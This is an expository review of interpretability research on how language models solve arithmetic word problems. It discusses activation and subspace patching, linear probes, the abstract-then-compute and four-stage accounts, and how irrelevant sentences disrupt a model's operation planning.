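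When researchers disabled an important attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. Together, these two responses made up for about 70 per cent of the lost score in the middle layers. As a hypothetical example, if a layer normally adds 10 to the score of "8", removing it might lower the score by only 3, because later layers make up the other 7. A researcher who looked only at the final output would greatly underestimate the layer's contribution.

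One proposed explanation was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, which encourages backups. McGrath and colleagues rule it out as the general cause because their model was trained without it. They offer no firm alternative.

Breaking patches are still useful, because compensation is usually incomplete. Beyond layer 13 it consistently made up for less than the full loss, so some effect remained. But if corrupting Emma's state at layer 14 hardly changed the answer, that would be weak evidence that the state plays no role. Restoring patches are a useful check here, because a component and its backup form an "either A or B" circuit, in which restoring either one is enough. The experiments tested recalled facts in a single model, so the 70 per cent figure may not apply to arithmetic.

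*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that later layers also counteract earlier ones when nobody has intervened on the model. It compares what different layers add to the residual stream using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Over about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, whereas layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other. For random vectors with as many dimensions as those in Llama 3.1 8B, anything below −0.1 would be a six-sigma event. The pattern appeared in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

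The correction is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, which in Llama-3 8B would include layers 13 to 18. Numbers and punctuation marks are among the tokens with the most corrections, so the answer position of a word problem is likely to be affected. Patrawala and colleagues also found that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's contribution. If a researcher inserts a clean attention output at layer 14, layer 15 may therefore routinely remove part of it. A modest patching effect may understate a component's contribution, and a feature visible after one layer may be partly gone after the next.

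### Patches that open a dormant pathway

A whole vector holds many things at once, so it is tempting to replace only the part that encodes the operation. Subspace patching does this by choosing a direction $v$ of length 1 and changing the state $h$ only along that direction, to match the state $h'$ from the other run:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Researchers usually train $v$ so that patching along it changes the output in the desired way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a direction found this way can have the desired effect even if the model does not use it.

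Their toy network turns an input $x$ into the three values $(x, 0, x)$. It then adds twice the second value to the third, without using the first, so its output equals its input. An input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. The third value carries the information, so copying it from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and changes the output from 1 to 5.

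Patching along the direction that mixes the first two values equally adds 2 to each, because the first value differs by 4 between the runs and the second by 0. The result is (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces exactly the intended output without changing the third value. It turns a difference in the first value, which doesn't affect the output, into a change in the second, which is always 0 in normal operation. Makelov and colleagues call the first value disconnected and the second dormant.

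The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. On the sentences about John and Mary, the researchers trained a direction in the MLP of layer 8 that was meant to encode which name came first. Patching it reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name by 46.7 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5 per cent. When they replaced the MLP's entire internal state, the model favoured the right name slightly more than before. Many such disconnected directions exist because this MLP compresses 3,072 internal values into 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the internal dimensions have no effect on the output.

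A direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 140.7 per cent, or by 127.5 per cent after a similar removal, and patching the whole stream reduced it by 123.6 per cent. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average. Makelov and colleagues explain that information cannot bypass the patch, because everything the model adds at a position goes through the stream. Information can bypass an MLP, however, because an MLP sits beside the stream.

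Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see these results as facts about how networks spread information over many values. They argue that, by the removal test, even the correct explanation would count as an illusion. They apply the test to the third value of the toy network, which everyone agrees is the right one. Removing the part of this direction that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along what remains gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

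The formula for subspace patching requires a direction of length 1, but this calculation uses the shortened direction without rescaling it. Rescaling it to length 1 changes the patched state to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the patch loses none of its effect. But the "illusory" direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because the toy network's output depends on its three values along only one direction. The removal test therefore can't separate the good direction from the bad one here, which supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the test but not their figure. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since a change of coordinates swaps the roles of the directions.

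The other objection is that patching the MLP direction in GPT-2 changed the model's actual prediction in only 4.2 per cent of cases, although the model gets 91.6 per cent of the sentences right. Wu and colleagues conclude that the search failed to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a single component seldom changes a prediction alone, and that three components with effects of this size would. That seems fair, but it doesn't explain why replacing the whole MLP state had no such effect. Whatever the phenomenon is called, comparing a subspace patch with a patch of the entire component is an easy safeguard.

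Cheng and colleagues replaced whole attention outputs, MLP outputs and layer outputs, and did not search for directions, so this objection barely applies to their results. However, patching the whole residual stream transfers everything the answer position contains at that layer, so they had to rely on the choice of problems to separate the operation from the numbers.

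## The two-stage result on simple word problems

Before replacing any internal states, Cheng and colleagues (EMNLP, November 2025) separately tested how well models set up a word problem and how well they calculate. The first half of their paper measures accuracy with and without chain of thought, and the second half looks for the same two skills inside a single forward pass.

### Four versions of one problem

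A wrong final answer seldom shows what went wrong. If a model answers "2" to Emma's problem, it probably subtracted, but if it fails on a five-step problem, it may have misread the story or made an arithmetic mistake. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested models on four versions of the problems in GSM8K and in SVAMP, an easier collection in which each problem needs a single operation. In one of their examples, Weng earns 12 dollars an hour for babysitting and has just babysat for 50 minutes.

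| Version | What the model reads | What it should write |
|---|---|---|
| Original | the story | 10 |
| Arithmetic computation | the bare expression 12 × (50/60) | 10 |
| Numerical abstraction | the story | 12 × (50/60) |
| Symbolic abstraction | the story, with x dollars and y minutes | x × (y/60) |

The arithmetic version removes the story and leaves only the calculation. In the two abstraction versions, the model has to work out what to do with the numbers but is told it need not simplify the expression. In the symbolic version, it has nothing to calculate.

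SVAMP already comes with an expression for every problem. For GSM8K, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite each question with letters and supply both the expression and the value of each letter. A program then put the numbers back in and compared the result with the known answer, and the researchers corrected the cases that failed. (One example fails this check as printed. It concerns the water in a mixture of drinks and comes to 0.15 litres instead of 15, because the expression divides by 100 although the values are already fractions.)

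They gave the four versions to Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, first under direct prompting and then with the instruction to think step by step. These are the average gains from chain of thought:

| Version | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Original | 62.8 |
| Arithmetic computation | 58.7 |
| Numerical abstraction | 17.6 |
| Symbolic abstraction | 6.7 |

Chain of thought helped far more with bare arithmetic than with the two abstraction versions, and almost as much with bare arithmetic as with the full problem. If the models had failed under direct prompting mainly because they misunderstood the story, it should have helped most with the abstraction versions. Without chain of thought, the models also did better on both abstraction versions than on the original problems. Cheng and colleagues conclude that calculation is what limits the models when they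 have to answer at once, and that chain of thought mainly helps them calculate.

We would expect this if a model has to perform all three operations of an expression such as (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 in a single pass. A low score under direct prompting is therefore poor evidence that a model can't work out which calculation a word problem requires.

The scoring differed slightly between versions. A program compared the integers and checked the numerical expressions with SymPy, a symbolic mathematics package. Because this check evaluates the expression, it would presumably also accept one in which the model had already done part of the arithmetic. The model can't do that arithmetic with letters, which may explain some of the gap between 17.6 and 6.7. GPT-4o-mini graded the symbolic expressions and agreed with the researchers on 94 per cent of 120 test answers. In both of the disagreements that the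 paper prints, GPT-4o-mini accepted an expression that the researchers rejected. The symbolic scores could therefore be slightly too high, though two cases are weak evidence.

### When setting up is the harder part

The models set up many problems incorrectly without chain of thought, so they had room to gain more than the average of 6.7 points. Llama-3 8B wrote a correct symbolic expression for 45.7 per cent of the GSM8K problems without chain of thought and for 56.7 per cent with it. Qwen2.5-7B went from 61.5 to 74.7 per cent. Both gained more than the average, but even with chain of thought, both still got more than a quarter of the problems wrong.

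The choice of letters causes some of these failures. The researchers normally used x, y, z and so on in a fixed order. Reversing the order lowered Llama-3 8B's score without chain of thought from 45.7 to 42.8 per cent, and picking letters at random lowered it to 41.0. Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.9 and 58.0 per cent in the same two tests. These losses are small, but changing the letters doesn't change the problem, so the symbolic version measures skill with algebraic notation as well as understanding of the story. It therefore probably underestimates how often a model knows which operations to use.

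The pattern partly reverses on SVAMP. The models again did better on the abstraction versions than on the original problems, though by a smaller margin. But even Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters did well on the bare arithmetic, often better than on either abstraction version. For a small model, computing 5 − 3 is easier than identifying it as the calculation a story requires. The claim that calculation is the bottleneck therefore holds best for multi-step problems.

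Other researchers have found that models have more trouble reading a word problem than computing its answer. Calais, Franco and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Text and Math in Word Problems*, used SymPy to turn word problems from GSM8K and from Brazil's largest college entrance exam into purely mathematical ones. Small models were 2 to 7 times less accurate on the full word problems than on the mathematical versions. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) tested models on harder mathematics set in narratives. Models that did well on the abstract problems did much worse on the narrative versions, and most of their errors were in formulating the problem.

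These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Cheng and colleagues. When a model is allowed to write out its steps, the arithmetic becomes much easier, so errors are more likely to come from setting up the problem. Exam questions and long narratives also need more interpretation than a simple word problem about apples. Whether set-up or arithmetic limits a model seems to depend on the kind of problem and on whether the model may write out its steps.

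The problems in the second half of the paper have only one or two operations and are much closer to SVAMP than to GSM8K. They hardly require the kind of calculation that produces the large gains in the table. The behavioural and internal results therefore support each other less than they may seem to, and the internal result needs separate evidence.

### Writing an expression and using one

If a model writes "5 + 3" when asked for the expression in Emma's problem, this shows that it can produce the expression, but not that it forms the expression internally when it answers "8" directly. Most adults, for example, could write 7 × 8 as a sum of sevens if asked, but they recall 56 without adding anything.

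Writing the expression also takes several forward passes. To write 12 × (50/60), the model predicts "12" in one pass, then the multiplication sign, then the bracket, and each pass can use what is already written. By the time the model predicts whether to divide or multiply by 60, half the structure is already there. A model could therefore be good at writing expressions but unable to represent a whole one at the answer position.

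Average scores also don't show whether a model correctly set up the problems it answered correctly. A model that sets up 60 per cent of problems correctly and answers 15 per cent correctly may have answered some of that 15 per cent without a correct set-up, for example by recalling a very similar problem.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, found some evidence that language models do not literally convert the story into an equation. They took the internal state at the last token of ordinary text and of short equations such as "3 × 1 − 2 = ?", some of them spelled out in words. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. In Google's Gemma-2-9b, the classifier was right every time at every layer above the input vectors. They then gave the model word problems from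 GSM8K. The states for these problems never crossed to the equation side, as they should have at some layer if the model first turned the story into an equation and then treated it like any other equation.

This result is evidence against the simple view that the model internally converts a word problem into "5 + 3 =" and then solves it like any written sum. It is only weak evidence against the model abstracting the operation. The classifier learned whatever best separates prose from equations, and a word problem is mostly prose. Both kinds of input could still represent addition in the same way, along directions that the classifier ignores. Kisako and colleagues also changed nothing in the model, so they couldn't test what it uses, as they acknowledge. They read the model's state at the end of the question, usually at a question mark, whereas Cheng and colleagues read it at the answer position.

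### The layers in three models

For the internal experiments, Cheng and colleagues wanted problems that the models could mostly solve, since a model's internal states are hard to interpret when its answers are wrong. They had a commercial language model write 1,200 templates, with 150 for each of the four basic operations and 150 for each of the four ways of adding or subtracting three numbers in a row, from x + y + z to x − y − z. They then filled the templates with common first names and whole numbers up to 50 to make 3,600 problems.

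Templates with opposite operations form closely matched pairs, but the topics, verbs and sentence patterns vary widely between pairs, which makes it harder for a single word to indicate the operation across all of them. At least one pair is printed with its labels swapped. Saving photos to a storage device is labeled as addition, although the question is how much space remains, and adding storage is labeled as subtraction. A few such errors would weaken the average differences between addition and subtraction problems and could hardly create them.

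The name "abstract-then-compute" suggests two stages, while the layers that the researchers report for Llama-3 8B fall into three bands. This is because they count the transfer of the operands as the first part of computing. Different measurements support the three bands:

| Layers | What happens | Scores of vocabulary tokens | Patches between matched problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 | the operation appears | "+" and words such as "add" rise | states from a problem with the same numbers and another operation |
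| 15–16 | the operands arrive | the two numbers rise | states from a problem with the same operation and other numbers |
| from 18 | the calculation begins | the result rises | the same patches, which now also carry the result |

The two other models in the study show the same order at different depths. In Qwen2.5-7B, the operation appears around layers 18 to 20 and the calculation begins at layer 22 or 23. In Qwen2.5-14B, the operation appears around layers 29 to 32 and the calculation begins at layer 36. The models have different numbers of layers, so their layer numbers aren't directly comparable. The researchers examined all four operations separately in each model, so the order isn't specific to addition.

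Each of these measurements is ambiguous on its own. Cheng and colleagues removed most of the ambiguity with cross-prompt patching, using prompts that differ in both operation and numbers.

### One problem's operation with another's numbers

In the clean problem, Emma has 5 apples and buys 3 (5 + 3 = 8). In the corrupted problem, Tom has 11 apples and eats 7 (11 − 7 = 4). The researchers run the model on Tom's problem and, one layer at a time, replace its state at the answer position with the state from Emma's problem. All later layers still have access to the word "eats" and the numbers 11 and 7.

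They track three possible answers. Tom's is 4 and Emma's is 8. The third, which they call the target answer, is 18, which the model gets if it applies Emma's operation to Tom's numbers (11 + 7).

If the stages occur at the layers indicated by the other measurements, a patch at layer 12 should make no difference. At that layer, the state from Emma's problem contains neither her operation nor her numbers. The later layers still bring in Tom's subtraction and numbers, so the model should answer 4. A patch at layer 14 should replace Tom's subtraction with Emma's addition, but the numbers have not yet reached the answer position. Layers 15 and 16 copy them from Tom's question, so the model should add 11 and 7, and its answer should shift towards 18.

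A patch at layer 16 comes after this transfer. Emma's state already holds addition, 5 and 3, and it replaces the state into which earlier layers had moved 11 and 7, so the answer should be 8. At layer 18 and above, Emma's state also contains the beginnings of the result, and 8 should be almost certain.

The researchers report log-probabilities, which are logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and −4.6 means a probability of 1 per cent. In Llama-3 8B, the curves largely followed the prediction:

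- The log-probability of 18 began to rise with patches at layer 13, peaked at layer 14 and fell from layer 15.
- That of 8 rose from layer 13, went on rising at layer 15 and levelled off by layer 18.
- That of 4 fell after layer 13.

The rise and fall of 18 is the most informative part. Because 18 is the answer to neither problem and appears in neither text, it can rise only if the model combines something from Emma's problem with something from Tom's. The curve for 8 is weaker evidence because 8 is the answer to the clean problem, so it would also rise if the answer position received only a finished 8. The fall of 4 is weaker still, since a patch that damaged the model would also cause it.

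The shape of the curve also distinguishes between different orders of arrival. Each of them predicts its own sequence of answers as the patch moves up through the layers:

| What Emma's answer position receives | Expected sequence of answers |
|---|---|
| the operation first, then the numbers | 4, then 18, then 8 |
| the numbers first, then the operation | 4, then 2, then 8 |
| operation and numbers together | 4, then 8 |
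| only the finished result | 4, then 8 |

If the numbers came first, then in some band of layers the patch would transfer Emma's 5 and 3 but leave Tom's subtraction in place, and the model would answer 5 − 3 = 2. The researchers didn't track the score of 2, which would have been a useful check. If the operation and numbers arrived together, or only the result arrived, the score of 18 should never rise. If it rose and stayed high, that would show that the state carries the operation, but not that the numbers ever join it. The rise at layers 13 and 14 and the fall from layer 15 are both needed to show that the operation arrives before the numbers.

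Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern with other combinations of operations in the clean and corrupted problems, which suggests that Emma's state transfers addition rather than merely erasing the information that Tom's problem is a subtraction. If it only erased that information and the model fell back on adding 11 and 7, the most natural mistake, 18 would still gain probability. But a model can't fall back on every operation at once.

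The log-probability of 8 began to rise at layer 13, which fits less well. If layers 13 and 14 held only the operation, it should not rise until the operands arrive at layer 15. Some of the information about 5 and 3 may reach the answer position early. The log scale may also exaggerate the effect, since a rise in probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 adds 4.6 to the log-probability, although the model would almost never give that answer in either case. The boundary between the operation and the operands is probably less sharp than the layer numbers suggest.

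The experiment also suggests that the operands reach the answer position as separate numbers rather than as a finished result. If the model had already computed 4 at Tom's "7" and only copied it to the answer position, a patch that changes the operation at layer 14 would come too late to produce 18. The model must still have access to 11 and 7 in some form after that layer. It could in principle have computed both 18 and 4 in advance and used the operation only to choose between them, but this seems unlikely, because the scores of the two operands themselves rise at layers 15 and 16, and because the model would have to compute a product and a quotient in advance as well.

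The curves for Qwen2.5-7B and 14B look much the same. The curve for the target answer begins to rise at the start of the abstraction band and peaks by its end. The clean answer is close to certain when the calculation starts.

### An operation without numbers

In the second kind of cross-prompt patch, the clean problem uses letters instead of numbers, for example "Emma has x apples and eats y", and asks for an expression. The correct expression is x − y, so the model's first token should be "x". The corrupted problem uses numbers, and its answer is 5 + 3 = 8. If the state patched in from the clean problem carries subtraction, the model should apply it to 5 and 3 and answer 2.

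In Llama-3 8B, the log-probability of 2 rose from layer 13 and peaked at layer 15, while the log-probability of 8 fell. Around the peak, 2 became more likely than 8. Patches at higher layers lowered both, as expected, because the clean run is about to output "x" and its later states push the model towards that letter.

The peak comes one layer later than in the experiment with two sets of numbers, likely because the symbolic problem has no competing numbers to bring in at layer 15. The lack of numbers also makes the result easier to interpret. When the clean problem was 5 + 3, an early trace of its operands could have affected the outcome. The symbolic problem contains only x and y, so the 5 and the 3 must come from the problem that receives the patch.

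The researchers also patched states between problems with different stories, using a closely matched pair of templates in one set of patches and random templates in another. With random templates, a state from a problem about seashells might go into one about stamps. The two sets gave nearly identical results. This is fairly good evidence that the state represents subtraction in general, since a state that carried mainly the meaning of "eats" or "gives away" would presumably work less well in an unrelated story. States from symbolic multiplication and division problems also changed the answers to concrete additions, which again rules out a simple tendency to default to one operation.

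In the symbolic run the model is about to write an expression, and in the other run it is about to give a number. The patch shows that the later layers can use the state from the first task in the second. This is better evidence than high accuracy on both tasks in the behavioural tests would be, because it connects the two tasks inside the model. It doesn't prove that the model forms the identical state when nobody intervenes.

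The middle layers also hold information that the next token doesn't require. The model can predict "x" without determining whether to add or subtract, since x + y and x − y begin with the same letter. Yet the middle layers already represent the operation strongly enough to change the answer in another run. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the model anticipates later output while it predicts the next token. Another possibility is that the model works out the operation in every word problem because training so often rewarded this. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but the choice matters little for the two-stage claim.

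After a patch at layer 14, the word "eats" is still in Tom's question, so the later layers could read it again and restore the subtraction. If they did so fully, the answer would go back to 4. In the symbolic patches, the new operation determined the answer often enough to reverse the prediction, so the later layers seem to rely largely on the operation already at the answer position. This is some evidence that the model needs this state as well as being able to use it, but a direct test would have to remove the operation without supplying a new one.

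### Two operations and other limits

Half of the templates have two operations, but Llama-3 8B solved only 16.5 per cent of those problems, and the researchers left it out of that part of the analysis. This was reasonable, since patching can't show how a model reaches correct answers if it seldom reaches them. The most detailed evidence for the two stages therefore comes from a model that mostly fails when it has to answer two-step problems directly.

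For the two Qwen models, the researchers repeated the vocabulary projections and the symbolic patches on problems with two operations. For example, a patch might put the state for x + y − z into a problem that asks for 20 − 6 + 4. If both operations transfer in the right order, the answer should change from 18 to 22. This is a harder test than a single operation, because the state has to record which operation belongs to which number. The appendix presents the resulting curves with almost no commentary, so the evidence for the order of the stages comes mainly from problems with one operation.

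All the problems were in English. In a language such as Japanese, which puts the verb at the end of the clause, the model would process both numbers before the verb that indicates the operation, such as "buys" or "eats". Researchers could test whether the operation still reaches the answer position first.

The study also examines only whole layers and their attention and MLP parts. It doesn't identify the attention heads that bring in the operation or the neurons that add the numbers, which Cheng and colleagues leave to later work. They say their models have at most 12 billion parameters, but this must be a mistake, because the internal experiments include Qwen2.5-14B. Much larger models might divide the computation differently.

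Qu and Gomes object that the result comes from synthetic one-step problems with a restricted vocabulary, and only from direct prompting. "One-step" is slightly unfair because some problems have two operations, but the rest is accurate. Cheng and colleagues themselves consider the division into set-up and calculation coarse and suggest that a finer one could reveal more.

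## A four-stage account, and the stage that an irrelevant sentence disrupts

Emma's problem needs only one operation, so a model that represents addition already has the whole plan. Most GSM8K problems need several operations in the right order, and we can learn little about those from the two-stage result. Qu and Gomes (September 2026) studied such problems in Meta's 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, using GSM-Symbolic, the problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues generated from templates. They report four stages, which they then used to look for the point where an irrelevant sentence leads the model to a wrong answer.

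### Janet's eggs in four stages

The example comes from GSM8K. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she earn a day?

| Stage | Ends at layer | What the model should represent by then |
|---|---|---|
| Schema Abstraction | 22 | x are produced, y and z are used up, the rest sells at price u |
| Operation Planning | 36 | (x − y − z) × u |
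| Operand Binding | 40 | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 |
| Computation | 80 | 18 |

The first stage removes Janet and the ducks and keeps the relations between the quantities. The second turns those relations into operations, the third fills in the numbers, and the fourth calculates. Cheng and colleagues treated the first two stages as one and counted the third as part of computing. The two Llama models fill in the numbers at similar relative depths, about halfway up, at layers 15 and 16 of 32 in the 8B model and at layer 40 of 80 in this one.

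For Emma's apples, the first two stages are hard to tell apart because "a quantity grows by another quantity" is nearly the same as x + y. The distinction makes more sense for Janet's eggs, where a model could represent that some eggs are used up and the rest sold before it selects two subtractions and a multiplication.

### How alike the states are

Llama-3.3-70B solves only 24.1 per cent of the GSM-Symbolic problems under direct prompting, but 95.0 per cent with chain of thought. Qu and Gomes took 1,200 problems that it solved directly, from 75 templates, and saved the residual stream at the answer position after every layer. They calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of states. Some pairs came from the same template, like Emma buying 3 apples and Tom buying 7, while others came from different templates and so had different stories.

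A program marked a boundary wherever the average similarity dropped unusually sharply from one layer to the next, and it found four. At layers 22 and 36, only the similarity between different templates fell. The similarity within templates first fell at layer 40, and both fell together at layer 80. Two problems from the same template differ in little except their names and numbers, so something specific to each problem must have reached the answer position at layer 40.

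The drops at layers 22 and 36 are harder to interpret. The states for different templates become less alike there, but each template has its own story and its own calculation, and either difference could cause the drops. If the model discarded the story and kept the structure, the states for different stories that need the same formula should become more alike. Comparing templates that share a formula would test this directly.

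The model solved only 24 per cent of the problems, and all 1,200 states also come from those it solved. This selection makes sense for studying how a correct answer forms, and Cheng and colleagues did the same, but it leaves open whether the model goes through the same stages when it fails. If it does, the stages describe how it processes any word problem, and its mistakes come from what a stage contains. If it doesn't, going through the stages in that order may be part of what makes an answer correct.

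### Names disappear and numbers arrive

Qu and Gomes trained linear probes on the same states to find out what changes at each boundary, with separate templates for training and testing. They repeated the experiment on 861 SVAMP problems that the model solved directly, using the same layer numbers as for GSM-Symbolic. In the table, 0.5 is chance.

| What the probe detects | GSM-Symbolic | SVAMP |
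|---|---|---|
| Names and objects from the story, around layer 22 | falls from 0.78 to 0.53 | falls from 0.71 to 0.51 |
| Operators | rises by layer 22 and stays high | 0.90 at layer 22, 0.98 from layer 36 |
| Operands, at layer 40 | jumps from chance to 0.77 | rises to 0.71 |
| Final answer, from layer 40 to layer 80 | rises from chance to 0.93 | rises from 0.58 to 0.95 |

The jump at layer 40 supports the interpretation of the third stage. It is good evidence because the probes and the similarity measure share no trained parameters. The SVAMP result adds to this evidence because the researchers compared versions of the same problem with different numbers, so the topic couldn't help the probe.

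The operator probe fits the account less well. The first stage is defined as producing a schema that does not yet contain the operations, but the operators are already readable at layer 22. By then the model may have identified that Janet's problem involves subtraction and multiplication, and it may work out their arrangement later, which would be a reasonable way to divide the two stages. The probes can't confirm this because Qu and Gomes had no way to label a complete plan. The formula (x − y − z) × u is equivalent to x × u − (y + z) × u, and nobody knows which version the model would use.

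It is also unclear exactly how the names are "stripped away". For a name to vanish from the stream, a later layer has to cancel it or add enough other material to obscure it, and a linear probe can't distinguish these cases. The names also remain at the tokens of the question, where later layers can read them again. Qu and Gomes observed something like this when they prompted the model for chain of thought and probed its state just before it began to write. The entity probe fell only to 0.68 at layer 22 and rose again at layer 40, presumably because the written solution would use the names. The operands and the final answer stayed near chance at that position, so the full sequence of stages seems to appear when the model is about to give an answer, as it is under direct prompting.

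We learn very little from the boundary at layer 80. It is the last layer, and the sample contains only correct answers, so the state there has to determine the answer, and we would expect a probe to find something. "Computation" therefore covers all 40 layers in the upper half of the model, and the boundary doesn't show where in those layers the model calculates 18.

### Looking for a plan

Without a probe for the plan, the evidence for the second stage comes from activation patching. GSM-P1 is a harder version of GSM-Symbolic in which each problem has one extra clause that requires one extra step. Qu and Gomes padded the easier problems with clauses that don't affect the answer, so that both versions had the same length. For example, "Emma has 5 apples, buys 3 and then eats 2" (answer 6) would be paired with "Emma has 5 apples, buys 3 and then goes home" (answer 8). They used 3,763 pairs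 in which the model got both problems right.

The first experiment gave the model the harder problem and, at one layer, replaced the states at all question tokens with those from the easier problem. The model then wrote out its reasoning and an answer. An effect of 1 means that the correct answer to the harder problem became as improbable as if the model had read the easier one, and an effect of 0 means that nothing changed. The effect was 1.00 below layer 22 and fell to 0.21 at layer 36. By then, most of the necessary information about the extra operation had already passed to the rest of the model, so replacing the question's states no longer made much difference.

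They repeated the experiment with 1,387 pairs from the same template, which differ only in their numbers. This time the effect was still 0.62 at layer 39 and dropped to 0.26 at layer 40. The comparison between the two experiments is probably the best evidence for the order of the second and third stages, because information about which operations to perform leaves the question's tokens in lower layers than information about the numbers does. The comparison also shows that the fall between layers 22 and 36 doesn't simply mark where this model stops taking information from the question's tokens.

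But both experiments let the model write out its reasoning, which takes many forward passes, and each new token can draw on the question again. The result then means that, in each of these passes, the model mostly takes information about operations from question states below layer 36. A model that chose one step at a time, without planning the whole problem, could produce the same curve. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about how the model answers in a single pass.

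The second experiment comes closer, because it changes the state at only one token. The researchers gave both problems the same written reasoning, for instance "5 + 3 = 8", which completes the easier problem but leaves out a step of the harder one. They then replaced the state at the last token of the reasoning and measured how likely the model was to write the four hash signs that precede its answer. The effect rose from 0.08 at layer 30 to 0.88 at layer 36. When they patched only the attention outputs, the effect spiked over the same layers.

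So the state at layer 36 contains enough information to determine whether the model stops or continues. Qu and Gomes take this as a sign that the state carries the plan, but it could instead carry something much simpler, such as a signal that no step remains. The model needs to compare the question with the reasoning to produce such a signal, but the signal need not specify any operation. Cheng and colleagues' patches provide more specific evidence, though only for short problems, because they changed the answer to Tom's problem to the result of a particular operation on the numbers in that problem.

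Qu and Gomes also ran the operand experiment with direct prompting, replacing only the state at the answer position in 333 pairs of problems that differ in their numbers. The effect rose from 0.12 at layer 39 to 0.48 at layer 40. When they replaced only the attention outputs, the effect reached 0.32 at layer 40 and fell back to zero at layer 41. This agrees with the probe results and indicates that attention brings the numbers to the answer position. Their direct-prompting evidence for planning comes from problems with a distracting sentence.

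### A sentence that should change nothing

Mirzadeh and colleagues created these distractors in 2024 and called them "NoOp" clauses, because they require no operation. In one of their problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama-3 8B both subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

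Irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy much more than new names and numbers did. Google's Gemma-2-9B-it fell from 79.1 per cent on GSM-Symbolic to 22.3 per cent, and OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model in the study, fell from 92.7 to 77.4 per cent. The models wrote out their reasoning and had eight solved examples in the prompt. Replacing these examples with eight versions of the same question without the irrelevant sentence did not restore Llama-3 8B's accuracy, though it helped some weaker models a lot. Using examples that contained irrelevant sentences did not restore Llama-3 8B's accuracy either.

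Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as further evidence that the models match patterns from their training data. Training problems usually contain only information that the solution needs, so a model may learn to convert every statement into an operation. For example, the researchers often saw models turn "discount" into multiplication, whatever the context.

However, some of the distractors are ambiguous. In one problem, the model must work out how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The donation doesn't affect the correct answer, but the word "if" makes it seem relevant. Part of the drop may therefore reflect how a model interprets an odd question.

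The statistical criticism of GSM-Symbolic doesn't apply to this result, because it didn't cover the distractors. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models on the ordinary variants and found a significant drop in only 8. Larger numbers in the variants explained some of those drops. More recent models still have trouble with irrelevant information. In *DAGGER* (2026), a study of word problems in Bangla, models trained for reasoning did much better than ordinary ones but lost 14 to 20 points when the problems contained distractors.

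### Where the distractor takes effect

Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release their distractor problems, so Qu and Gomes made new ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three irrelevant clauses for each template, and the researchers picked one. They also wrote a "filler" version, which uses the same number in a harmless description. With chain of thought, Llama-3.3-70B solved 78.0 per cent of the problems with a distractor and 89.8 per cent of those with filler, compared with 95.0 per cent of the originals. Filler without any digits lowered accuracy by only 1 point. An extra number therefore reduces accuracy somewhat by itself, and a sentence that seems to call for an operation reduces it considerably more. The 17-point drop is still far smaller than the drop Mirzadeh and colleagues saw in smaller models.

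To locate the failure, Qu and Gomes selected 346 pairs in which the model solved the version with filler but not the one with the distractor. They replaced the states of the distractor question with those of the filler question and again let the model write out its solution. The effect was 1.00 up to layer 22 and 0.10 at layer 36. Because it fell over the same layers as in the experiment with an extra operation, they conclude that the distractor corrupts the plan. They argue that the effect should have fallen at layer 40 if the distractor had confused the model about which number goes where.

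The experiment shows when the harm spreads from the question to the rest of the model, but not where it begins. The error could still arise in the first stage, at the tokens of the question. If the tokens of "five of them were a bit smaller" already contained an instruction to subtract by layer 10, a patch at layer 20 would overwrite them and repair the answer completely, as Qu and Gomes observed.

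The direct-prompting version of the experiment, which replaced only the state at the answer position, is more relevant to a single pass. The effect rose from almost zero at layer 22 to 0.52 at layer 36, and attention outputs had their largest effect at or just before layer 36. Both versions of a question contain the same numbers, and the operands don't become readable at this position until layer 40. So by layer 36 the answer position seems to hold something other than the operands that helps decide between the right and the wrong answer, and an operation plan is a good candidate. This is the study's best evidence for planning without written reasoning, although an effect of about half leaves much for later layers to contribute.

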